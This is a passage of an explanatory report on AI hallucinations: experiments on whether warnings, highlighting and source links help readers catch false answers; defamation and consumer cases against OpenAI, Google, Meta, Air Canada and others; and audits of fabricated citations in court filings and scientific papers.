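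A confidence signal is also limited by the model's ability to detect its own errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes between knowing how often one is wrong and knowing which answers are wrong. A model that attaches "70 percent sure" to every answer may be well calibrated, but the label doesn't help readers choose what to check. Models can do better than that, but the paper finds that even their best confidence signals fail to separate many right answers from wrong ones.

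Some search tools highlight doubtful passages in color. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this and other features on a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. They used answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control and adult vaccines. One group saw answers with low-confidence passages highlighted in orange, and some of these answers also had high-confidence passages in green. This group trusted the answers less than people who saw no highlighting, and the drop was larger for answers with only orange highlighting.

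Li and Aral conclude that highlighting reduces trust whether the model's confidence is high or low. Their experiment doesn't quite support this, because no participant saw green highlighting alone. They also asked how much people trusted the whole answer, so it isn't clear whether orange highlighting made readers doubt the highlighted passages in particular, as it is meant to.

#### Links to sources

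In Li and Aral's experiment, links to sources raised trust in the answers, and broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. The effect was stronger among people without a college degree. A user who never opened the broken links Grok 3 gave in the Tow Center's test would have had no reason to trust its answers less.

Blanchard and colleagues are more positive about links. They found that cited sources tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers because they make checking easier, but explanations can increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Both findings about links can be true, because a link helps a reader who opens it and finds that the page says something else, but for everyone else it only makes the answer look well researched. Li and Aral found that people clicked more when an answer had links. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, however, the chatbot always gave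 links to its sources, and these made up only 1 percent of the outside pages that participants visited.

#### Tools for checking

Liao and Sundar tested a button that let people see whether evidence supported the assistant's answer. Some participants had to click it to continue, some could choose whether to click it, and others had no button. Nearly half of those with a choice used it. Trust in the assistant fell only among people who clicked.

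The people who chose to click may have already been more suspicious, so their lower trust is not good evidence that the button worked. The group that had to click is a fairer test, because people were assigned to it at random. But if a developer required a click before every answer, users would probably get annoyed and start clicking without reading. An optional button avoids that, but more than half of the people who had one ignored it, even when the chatbot gave them false medical information.

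### How far the results apply

False answers were far more common in these experiments than in ordinary use. The chatbot was wrong half the time in Yazan and colleagues' study and every time in Liao and Sundar's. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), each participant saw seven or eight false answers, as many true ones, and a few refusals. OpenAI found major errors in about one in twenty responses from GPT-5 thinking. People who see errors so rarely have less reason to stay alert, so the experiments may overestimate how many errors people notice.

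Other features of the experiments, however, may have made participants less likely to notice errors than ordinary users. Participants answered questions that somebody else had chosen, and they had little at stake. Yazan and colleagues, for example, paid an extra ten pence per question. A patient deciding whether to take a drug has a stronger reason to check, and someone asking about their own work may know enough to spot a mistake.

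Many of the chatbots in these studies were also partly or wholly simulated. The participants who saw refusals read answers that the researchers had prepared in advance and displayed as if a program were typing them. Chen, Ren and colleagues used mock-up interfaces to test safety cues on older Chinese adults, and they mainly measured whether people intended to check the answers, which is easier than checking them.

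Most of the experiments also lasted a single session. Someone who discovers an invented reference may check every reference for months afterward, while someone who gets a hundred good answers may stop checking. Both seem likely, and a twenty-minute test can't show which is more common. The companies that run chatbots and search engines could find out by varying warnings and links for real users and following them over time. Li and Aral think the companies are unlikely to publish the results.

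## Who has been harmed by false answers, and who must answer for it?

A false answer can harm the finances or health of someone who believes it. A false accusation of a crime can also harm someone who has never used a chatbot. Most known lawsuits are about false accusations, and few have brought the plaintiff any money. By late 2025, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*, no American court had awarded damages for defamation by an AI chatbot.

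### False accusations

In March 2023, lawyers for Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened OpenAI with what would have been the first known defamation suit over ChatGPT. The chatbot had generated the false claim that Hood went to prison over a bribery scandal at a company that printed banknotes. He had actually reported the bribery. He later dropped the matter without going to court.

Weeks later, Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, asked ChatGPT for examples of sexual harassment by professors at law schools. One answer falsely accused Jonathan Turley of George Washington University of harassing a student on a trip to Alaska and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. Turley publicized the error but did not sue.

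Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights commentator, sued OpenAI in Georgia in June 2023. A journalist named Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied that it could not open his link. After more attempts, it produced a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzling from the foundation. The accusation was made up. Riehl discovered this within about 90 minutes, and the ABA Journal reports that he never published the accusation.

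Defamation law generally requires a false statement of fact that reaches someone other than its subject, injures the subject's reputation, and involves some fault by the publisher. In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, giving three reasons that were each sufficient on their own.

Warnings were central to Cason's finding that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as stating "actual facts". Dori (2025), in *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*, points out that ChatGPT had told Riehl it could not read the complaint, which dated from after its training data ended. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things. General warnings do little to make readers careful, but these were specific, and Riehl did doubt the answer. The ruling is therefore weaker support than it may seem for the idea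 that small print under every answer protects a developer.

The second reason was that Walters had not shown fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would hallucinate. Cason answered that this rule would make OpenAI liable for every error however careful it had been, which is strict liability rather than negligence. Walters needed to show what precautions a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have taken, and that OpenAI had not taken them, but he offered no evidence of either.

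As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", which in American law means publishing a statement knowing it is false or with reckless disregard for whether it is. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made industry-leading efforts to prevent such errors, and Walters did not rebut this. It is hard to see how he could have met the standard anyway, since nobody at OpenAI knew about this particular statement, even though the company knew that its model made false ones.

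Finally, Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, calls the lawsuit "terrible" and draws only limited lessons from it. One of his concerns is that OpenAI, as the biggest company in the field, more or less sets the industry standard a judge would use to assess its care. Smaller developers might find that standard harder to meet.

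#### Suits against Google and Meta

Later plaintiffs have had stronger facts. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed in late 2024 that customers were canceling contracts. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers said they had learned through Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the company. Unlike Walters, Wolf River may be able to prove that readers believed the false statement and took their business elsewhere. It sued Google in March 2025. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes an unresolved dispute over whether the case belonged in state or federal court.

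In Illinois, a plaintiff sued Google over an AI Overview stating that he was serving a life sentence for several murders. Google's request to dismiss the case was pending in November 2025, according to *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (Mealey's, 2025).

Robby Starbuck, an activist against corporate diversity programs, sued Meta because its chatbot had falsely placed him at the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him as an adviser on political bias in its AI. In October he sued Google in Delaware for $15 million over 22 outputs, which included false accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record.

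In July, Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Google relied on the Walters ruling, but the Delaware judge found it of little help because Cason had decided that case after both sides had gathered evidence. Starbuck's complaint did not mention Google's disclaimers, so Adams could not yet tell what they had said or who had seen them. Starbuck also said he had warned Google about false statements, publicly in 2023 and 2024 and in two letters to its legal department in the summer of 2025. All 22 outputs came after the second letter. If the letters identified the same falsehoods and the responsible employees did nothing, that could be evidence of actual malice.

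The decision is not a finding against Google, because at this stage Delaware courts ask only whether a plaintiff could conceivably win. Some of Starbuck's evidence is odd. He says that Google's AI produced a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to trust a system that he says constantly produces falsehoods. Adams accepted that the number might be right, which was enough to meet the standard. But a language model has no access to such a number unless its developer supplies it, so the figure may well be another hallucination.

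American internet companies usually defend themselves with Section 230, a law that protects them from liability for what other people post. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that it does not cover text that a company's own AI generates. Google's motion against Starbuck did not depend on Section 230, and Google accepted, for the purposes of that motion, that AI output can be defamatory.

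#### The Munich ruling

German courts have gone further. In January 2026, someone searched Google for a Munich publisher's name along with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and other dishonest practices, mixing up the publisher with unrelated companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

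The publisher and a related company complained to Google by email on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they used. On February 10, a search still produced similar text. On May 28, the Munich Regional Court ordered Google to stop making most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

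Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, so it should be liable only after someone had alerted it to an obvious violation. LG München I (2026) rejected this argument, reasoning that the overview was Google's own statement because it organized the material in its own way and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. If Google were not responsible for these claims, the publishers would have had nobody to sue, since the claims did not come from the linked websites.

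Google also argued that users know they should check AI answers against the links. The judges compared the overview to a newspaper headline, whose publisher is liable for a false claim even if the article corrects it. They added that a summary would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

Walters and the publishers sought different remedies, so the two rulings are less opposed than they look. Walters wanted damages, which require fault. The publishers wanted Google to stop, and German law allowed the court to order that without proof of fault. They received no damages. DPA reported in *German court finds Google liable for false AI answers in landmark case* (2026) that the German ruling was not final.

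In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) sees German courts converging on company liability for false AI output, citing a Hamburg ruling on a chatbot's fabrication and a Frankfurt ruling that accepted such liability in principle. Vetrugno concludes that any company that offers a generative system to the public now "owns what that system says". That is a little too strong, because the Munich judges stressed that the overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable. A company that displayed a prominent warning might have a better defense.

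### Wrong information for customers

The best-known case about a company's chatbot may not involve a language model. On November 11, 2022, nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died. Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto, and its chatbot wrote that customers who had already traveled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied. The airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

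In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) ruled for a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia on the basis of negligent misrepresentation. This required a duty of care, a careless, inaccurate statement, and a customer who reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it was using, but the legal reasoning does not depend on that.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since it treated part of the airline's website as a separate legal person. The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to the correct policy. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 (Canadian) for flights that should have cost $979.48, so the airline owed the difference of $650.88, plus interest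 and fees.

The Higher Regional Court in Hamm, Germany, reached a similar result in May 2026 in a case that did involve an AI chatbot. Aesthetify, a cosmetic medicine company, has two managing directors known as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". Both are doctors, but neither has a specialist qualification. A chatbot on the company's website called them specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments", two specialties that do not exist. Each time, it offered to make an appointment.

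According to the judgment, published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that its website contained no false information about the two doctors. After the association complained, the company had the chatbot changed to give neutral replies to questions about specialists, and added a filter that blocked the word. The judges reasoned that since the company could do this afterward, it had enough control to be responsible. They ordered it to stop and to pay €260 in costs. The association did not have to show that the answers had misled any patient.

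DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) takes the Canadian and German decisions as signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website. That seems right, though neither decision is a strong precedent. The Canadian one comes from a small-claims tribunal, and the German one was not final as of June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

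### Injury to health

In 2025, Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk reported a case of bromide poisoning in a medical journal. A 60-year-old man had come to an emergency room with hallucinations, claiming that his neighbor was poisoning him. For three months, he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide. The doctors said he bought it online "after consultation with ChatGPT", according to 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per liter, more than 200 times the top of the normal range, and he spent three weeks in the hospital.

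The bromide clearly made the man ill, but ChatGPT's role is less certain. *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide* points out that the doctors never saw the conversation and could only guess that he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It noted that context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. This result makes the man's account plausible but does not confirm it.

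The answer he received may not have been false. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the chatbot's error may have been failing to ask what the substitute was for. The man had also decided to give up chloride before he consulted the chatbot. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) says that headlines sensationalized the report. OpenAI told Live Science in 2025 that it was working to reduce such risks and to train its products to suggest seeking professional advice. No lawsuit is known to have followed.

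#### The EU's product liability rules

A European patient with a similar injury may soon find it easier to get compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect or the causal link.

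The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data, unless the property or data is used only for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial loss or damage to reputation, so Moffatt, Walters and Wolf River would all have to rely on other laws.

Even a claim for physical injury may fail, because information is not a product under the directive's preamble. In 2021, under the older rules, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a woman who had followed an Austrian newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The court decided that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue the same about a chatbot's answer. The patient could reply that a chatbot is software whose function is to generate advice,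 while a newspaper only carries it, so a dangerous answer is a malfunction. The patient's argument seems better to me in principle, but no court has yet ruled on it under the new rules.

### Regulators

On March 30, 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because ChatGPT's information about people was not always accurate. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making several changes. People could now ask OpenAI to delete inaccurate information about them, but the company told the Garante that correcting it was technically impossible for the time being.

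In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. The Court of Rome's judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), lists the alleged violations: failing to report a data breach, training models without a proven legal basis, giving users too little information about privacy, not checking users' ages, and not running a publicity campaign the Garante had required. The list does not include inaccurate answers, which were one of the original reasons for the order.

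The court annulled the fine in March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court decided the case entirely on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged violations. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the fine as the only final enforcement action of its kind in Europe, so the annulment left Europe with no such action.

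Complaints by noyb, an Austrian privacy group, have raised the question of accuracy more directly. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate. In April 2024, noyb complained that ChatGPT had repeatedly given the wrong birthday for a public figure instead of saying that it did not know. Noyb's founder, Max Schrems, confirmed in Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) that he was the public figure. The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024) reports that, according to noyb, OpenAI again replied that it could not correct the data.

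The second complaint is about a much worse error. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* notes that the answer correctly gave his hometown and the number and sex of his children. These details would make the story more convincing to anyone who knew him. In its *Complaint* (2025), noyb accused OpenAI of violating the accuracy rule and asked the Norwegian regulator to order the company to delete the output and adjust the model.

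Neither complaint had produced a decision by the start of 2026. The Austrian and Norwegian regulators had passed them to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main European office, and noyb listed both as pending. The accuracy rule fits a customer database, where a clerk can find and correct a wrong birthday. A language model has no such entry to correct, though its developer can train it to abstain or can block answers about a particular person. It is still unclear whether either measure would satisfy the GDPR. The accuracy rule also protects only people, so the Munich publishers could not use it.

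In March 2023, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate OpenAI and halt further releases of its GPT models. That July, the commission sent OpenAI a long list of questions, including some about how it handled false or disparaging statements about real people. No penalty is known to have resulted. The commission's 2026 inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic also concerns consumer protection, but the commission has reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, so false statements do not appear to be the main subject.

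### Who pays?

The law is clearest about the liability of a business that uses a chatbot to serve its own customers, because the business chooses to use the chatbot, profits from it and can change or remove it. It is less clear whether the business can recover its losses from the chatbot's supplier. Aesthetify had hired a contractor to build and train its system, but the Hamm court only had to decide what Aesthetify owed the public. The contract between the two companies may determine whether Aesthetify can recover its losses.

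Developers prefer to put the responsibility on users. Under OpenAI's terms, as quoted by the American think tank AEI, users "must evaluate Output for accuracy". This is a reasonable argument against a user who ignored a clear warning. Courts have also held users responsible for what they do with false output, penalizing lawyers who cited invented cases. But the argument is poor against Holmen or Wolf River, who never agreed to any terms with the company whose product described them falsely.

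Warnings may also lose some legal force as chatbots improve. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects courts to find it harder to assume that readers do not take the answers as fact. Under English law, a plaintiff would also have to show that the statement caused serious harm to someone's reputation, and it is unsettled who counts as the publisher of an AI's answer. Since answers vary from one user to the next, it is hard to show how many people saw a particular falsehood. The best evidence is in the developer's records, which a plaintiff normally can't see unless the case gets far enough for a court to order their release.

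The most promising compromise is to hold developers responsible once someone has told them about a specific false statement. Walters never asked OpenAI for a retraction, while Starbuck says he complained to Google repeatedly. The Munich judges were willing to consider that Google's duty to check might begin only when someone complains, and found that the publishers had complained. This rule would answer Cason's objection that developers cannot be liable for every error, but it would do nothing about harm before the first complaint. Wolf River, for example, learned of the false claim only after customers had canceled. Aesthetify could also correct its error by blocking the word "specialist", but a general chatbot is harder to correct because it can make the same accusation in many different words.

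## Has false output spread into court filings, research and the web?

A court order that stops a company's chatbot from repeating a false statement does not remove the copies that users have already pasted into briefs, articles and papers. In November 2022 Michael Black, who had caught Galactica inventing papers, predicted that scientists would cite such papers and that others would copy the citations. Other critics expected chatbots to do similar damage to websites and the news. People have since found invented material in all of these places, but how common it is is harder to establish because much of the evidence consists of counts rather than rates.

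A count of errors can rise while the technology improves. Suppose people ask a chatbot for 1,000 references and half are fake. If a better model invents only a tenth, but people now ask for 20,000, the number of fakes rises from 500 to 2,000. Counts also rise when more people look for errors. A rate, such as the share of papers with a fake reference, adjusts for growth in the number of papers, but it will still rise if more authors start using chatbots.

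### Question sites and news sites

The programming site Stack Overflow banned answers written with ChatGPT on December 5, 2022, five days after the chatbot's release. Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* quotes the moderators' explanation that its "average rate of getting correct answers" was too low. Their main difficulty was checking the answers, which often looked good and took almost no work to produce, while finding a mistake in one could require a careful reading by someone who knew the subject. ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform* quotes the moderators as writing that thousands of these answers had "effectively swamped" the site's volunteers.

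Even if 70 percent of the answers were right, the volunteers would still have to read all of them to find the wrong ones. Stack Overflow (2022) called the ban temporary, but its *Policy* (2026) still prohibited such posts in July 2026 and had extended the ban to other generative AI. *Unraveling the Impact*, which compared the site with Reddit, found that people wrote their answers differently after the ban. It analyzed language and votes, so it does not show whether the answers became more accurate.

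News publishers made similar mistakes under their own names. In January 2023 the American technology site CNET reviewed 77 short articles, mostly about personal finance, that it had produced with an AI tool, and corrected 41 of them. One article gave the first-year earnings on $10,000 at 3 percent a year as $10,300, when the correct figure is $300. Some of the other corrections were minor, so fewer than 41 of the articles contained a hallucination.

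Many sites that now publish machine-written news have less of a reputation to protect than CNET did. In June 2026 Techdirt published a complaint from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, about a site called News-USA Today. Over two months, the site had quoted five EFF experts who do not exist. The complaint shows how easily invented people can appear in what looks like news, but it does not show how many readers saw the quotes.

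### Courts

The best-known case of invented legal citations is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. In 2023 the plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing at least six decisions that do not exist, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the plaintiff's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written.

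Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 that June and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He objected especially to their conduct after the opinions were questioned, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, started the database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were really a problem.

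A researcher who tracks hallucinations in legal filings had found 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). His database normally includes a case only if a court has found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, so an accusation from the other side is not enough. It misses any fake citation that nobody noticed or that the judge chose not to mention. It may also include a few cases that had nothing to do with AI. In an early Australian case, the judges wrote only that a man's submissions may have had help from a program such as ChatGPT.

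Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by the time of Robert's article. The total of 1,390 is more than in all previous years combined, but the quarterly count has fallen throughout the year. At the same pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200.

Charlotin mostly credits better AI models for the decline, but delays in finding cases may also explain some of it. The database held 1,455 cases on May 17, so it gained 879 in six months, but the quarterly figures suggest that only about 700 of these date from that period. The others would be older cases that he found late, and he may still find more from this fall.

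If the decline is real, the risk per user has probably fallen even faster, because more lawyers are using AI. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96 percent of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. However, she notes that most of the cases in the database involve people representing themselves, and a survey of law firms provides little evidence about their use of AI.

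"I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," Charlotin told Robert. That is reasonable, since courts around the world handle millions of cases a year. In other countries, where court records are often harder to search than in the United States, the known numbers are much smaller. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 cases only in October, including suspected ones.

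The errors may also be getting harder to find. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a US appeals court, which observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of "false quotes" or misstatements of the law. A clerk can identify an invented case with one search, but has to read a real case to see that it doesn't support the argument. A decline in invented cases may therefore overstate the improvement.

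Charlotin said in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that some lawyers who file fake citations still win because they are right on the merits. The article also reports a New York judge's warning that the errors waste the court's and the opposing party's time and money, and may harm the reputations of judges whose names appear on the fake opinions.

### Consultants' reports

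In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of the approximately A$440,000 that the Australian government had paid for a review of the system that penalizes welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that do not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model. The firm maintained that the errors did not affect its recommendations. That may be true, but a government pays for a review partly to be assured that someone has read the sources.

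Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI*, describes hallucinations in a report by Deloitte's competitor KPMG. These cases show that the firms' own reviews can fail, but nobody has published an audit of consultants' reports in general, so how often they fail is unknown.

### Fabricated references in research

The evidence from science is better because researchers can look up millions of references automatically. They began by testing what chatbots write. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an early test in which ChatGPT gave five references on a medical topic. None of the titles existed, and the identification numbers it gave from PubMed, the main index of medical research, belonged to unrelated papers. In a 2024 test on medical reviews, GPT-4 fabricated 28.6 percent of its references and Bard 91.4 percent.

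A year later, researchers had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental health. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, report that the model fabricated nearly 20 percent of the 176 references, and that 45 percent of the real ones contained errors. These tests covered different subjects, so they do not show a clear trend. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* found that models with web search still invent references.

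Few of these fakes would reach print if authors looked up every reference. In the survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), about 87 percent of researchers who answered the question said they always verify references from AI tools, even ones that look perfect. However, studies of published papers show that some authors do not always check their references.

#### How many reach published papers

The studies of published papers use different methods. For a letter to *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues examined about 97 million references in biomedical papers. They looked for references whose identification number led to a different work, then searched several large databases for the titles of those references. They counted a reference as fabricated only if its title was in none of the databases.

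*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched databases for the titles of 111 million references. The references came from papers on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before peer review, and in PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers. Some real references fail to match any database because of formatting errors or obscure sources. The share that failed was fairly stable until late 2022, so the study used it as a baseline and counted only the excess as hallucinated. For example, if the share rose from 1 percent to 1.4 percent, the estimated hallucination rate would be 0.4 percent of references. This method estimates how many references are fake but does not identify them.

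Naddaf and Quill of *Nature* took part in a third analysis. The company Grounded AI ran its checking tool on about 4,000 publications from 2025, and *Nature*'s reporters checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They confirmed that 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. The references in another 22 were genuine, and 13 cases remained unclear.

Others have examined computer science conferences. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) checked every paper from three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) uses data from GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection tools, on papers accepted by NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences.

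| Analysis | What it covered | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz's audit | Biomedical papers | 0.2% of papers had a fake reference |
| *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* | Papers at NeurIPS | 1.1% of papers |
| Naddaf and Quill | Publications from five large publishers | At least 1.6% of publications |
| Sakai and colleagues | Papers at three language-technology conferences | 2.6% of papers |
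| Zhao and colleagues | Four collections of preprints and papers | 0.2% to 1.9% of references |

The rates have risen steeply. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that Topaz found fabricated references in one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. At the language-technology conferences, the share rose from about 0.3 to 2.6 percent in one year. More publishing cannot explain these increases, because they are in the share of papers, and more searching cannot explain them either, because each team applied the same method to every year it studied.

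The size of the problem is much less certain. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample from PubMed Central had an average of 51 references, so their rate of 0.27 percent fake references means about one fake for every seven papers. Topaz's audit used the same archive but found that only one in 458 papers had a fake. One reason for the gap is that the audit ignored references without a standard identification number, which an invented reference may well lack. Practical Neurology adds that Topaz's team estimated how many of the references it flagged were fake, but not how many fakes it missed.

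Zhao and colleagues may err in the other direction, since databases do not index every real work and can be slow to add new ones. The true rate for biomedical papers probably lies between the two results. Their total of 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 is also an estimate, which assumes that the trend up to August continued for the rest of the year. *Nature*'s rough estimate of 110,000 publications for 2025 applies the rate from its sample to the year's roughly 7 million scholarly publications.

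Topaz's team could not tell whether a fake citation came from a chatbot, from deliberate fraud or from a paper mill, a business that sells authorship of papers. But Zhao and colleagues found more fakes in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance, and in fields where such wording was common. The steepest rise came in mid-2024, about eighteen months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao's team suggests the delay may reflect the arrival of AI tools that search the literature and write the citations themselves.

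#### Checking the checkers

Automatic tools for finding fake references raise many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of these tools on 104 references, including 33 they knew were problematic.

| Tool | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
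| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The tools would do even worse on ordinary papers, where fakes are rare. In a set of 10,000 references with 30 fakes, a tool with RefChecker's error rates would flag 29 of the fakes and about 5,000 real references. Careful studies therefore check by hand. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which covers research on computing education, began with 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 as hallucinated. At the field's largest conference, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, but the study still describes hallucinated references as relatively rare.

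An audit can also miss fakes because its software fails to read a paper's references. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) rechecked 50 survey papers about AI and found 13 fabricated references in four of them. An earlier version of the audit had extracted no citations from 16 of the papers, including three of the four with fabricated references.

The two studies also differ on how fakes are distributed. In the recheck, one paper contained seven of the 13 fakes, and 46 papers contained none. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the increase came from papers with a small proportion of unmatched references. Fifty papers are too few to settle the question, but the answer affects what editors should do. If fakes are concentrated in a few bad papers, editors can reject those and lose little, but if otherwise sound papers contain one or two each, somebody has to check every reference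 list.

### How journals, conferences and arXiv responded

Some editors now check references. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political science journal, told *Nature* that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references, and does not let their authors resubmit. The publisher Springer Nature withdraws submissions with hallucinated references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the conclusions are unaffected.

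Journals seem to catch many fakes. Grounded AI's chief executive told Naddaf and Quill that its tool flags about ten times as many problems in submissions as in published papers. His company sells the tool to publishers, but Johnston's experience is consistent with his claim. Zhao and colleagues, however, followed bioRxiv preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3 percent of the hallucinated references remained. They could follow only accepted papers, so they did not count any fakes in papers that journals rejected.

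Conferences have also become stricter. GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references in submissions to ICLR 2026, another major AI conference, and flagged 9,000 for people to check. The organizers rejected every paper in which they confirmed a hallucinated reference. Badalova and Mayr report that ACL, a leading language-technology conference, found references to nonexistent work in more than 100 papers it had already accepted for 2026.

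arXiv's moderators do not systematically check references, although the papers they reject contain more fakes than those they accept. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of non-existent citations get through. In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked output from a language model. The threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", in a phrase that CERN Courier (2026) quotes from its scientific director. A section chair must confirm each ban, and authors can appeal, according to The Next Web.

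Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) supported the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. The ban could still deter careless authors, who can avoid it by spending an hour looking up their references. It will do less to stop authors from citing real papers for claims those papers do not make, a problem Zhao and colleagues consider more common and harder to detect.

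### Black's forecast and LeCun's reply

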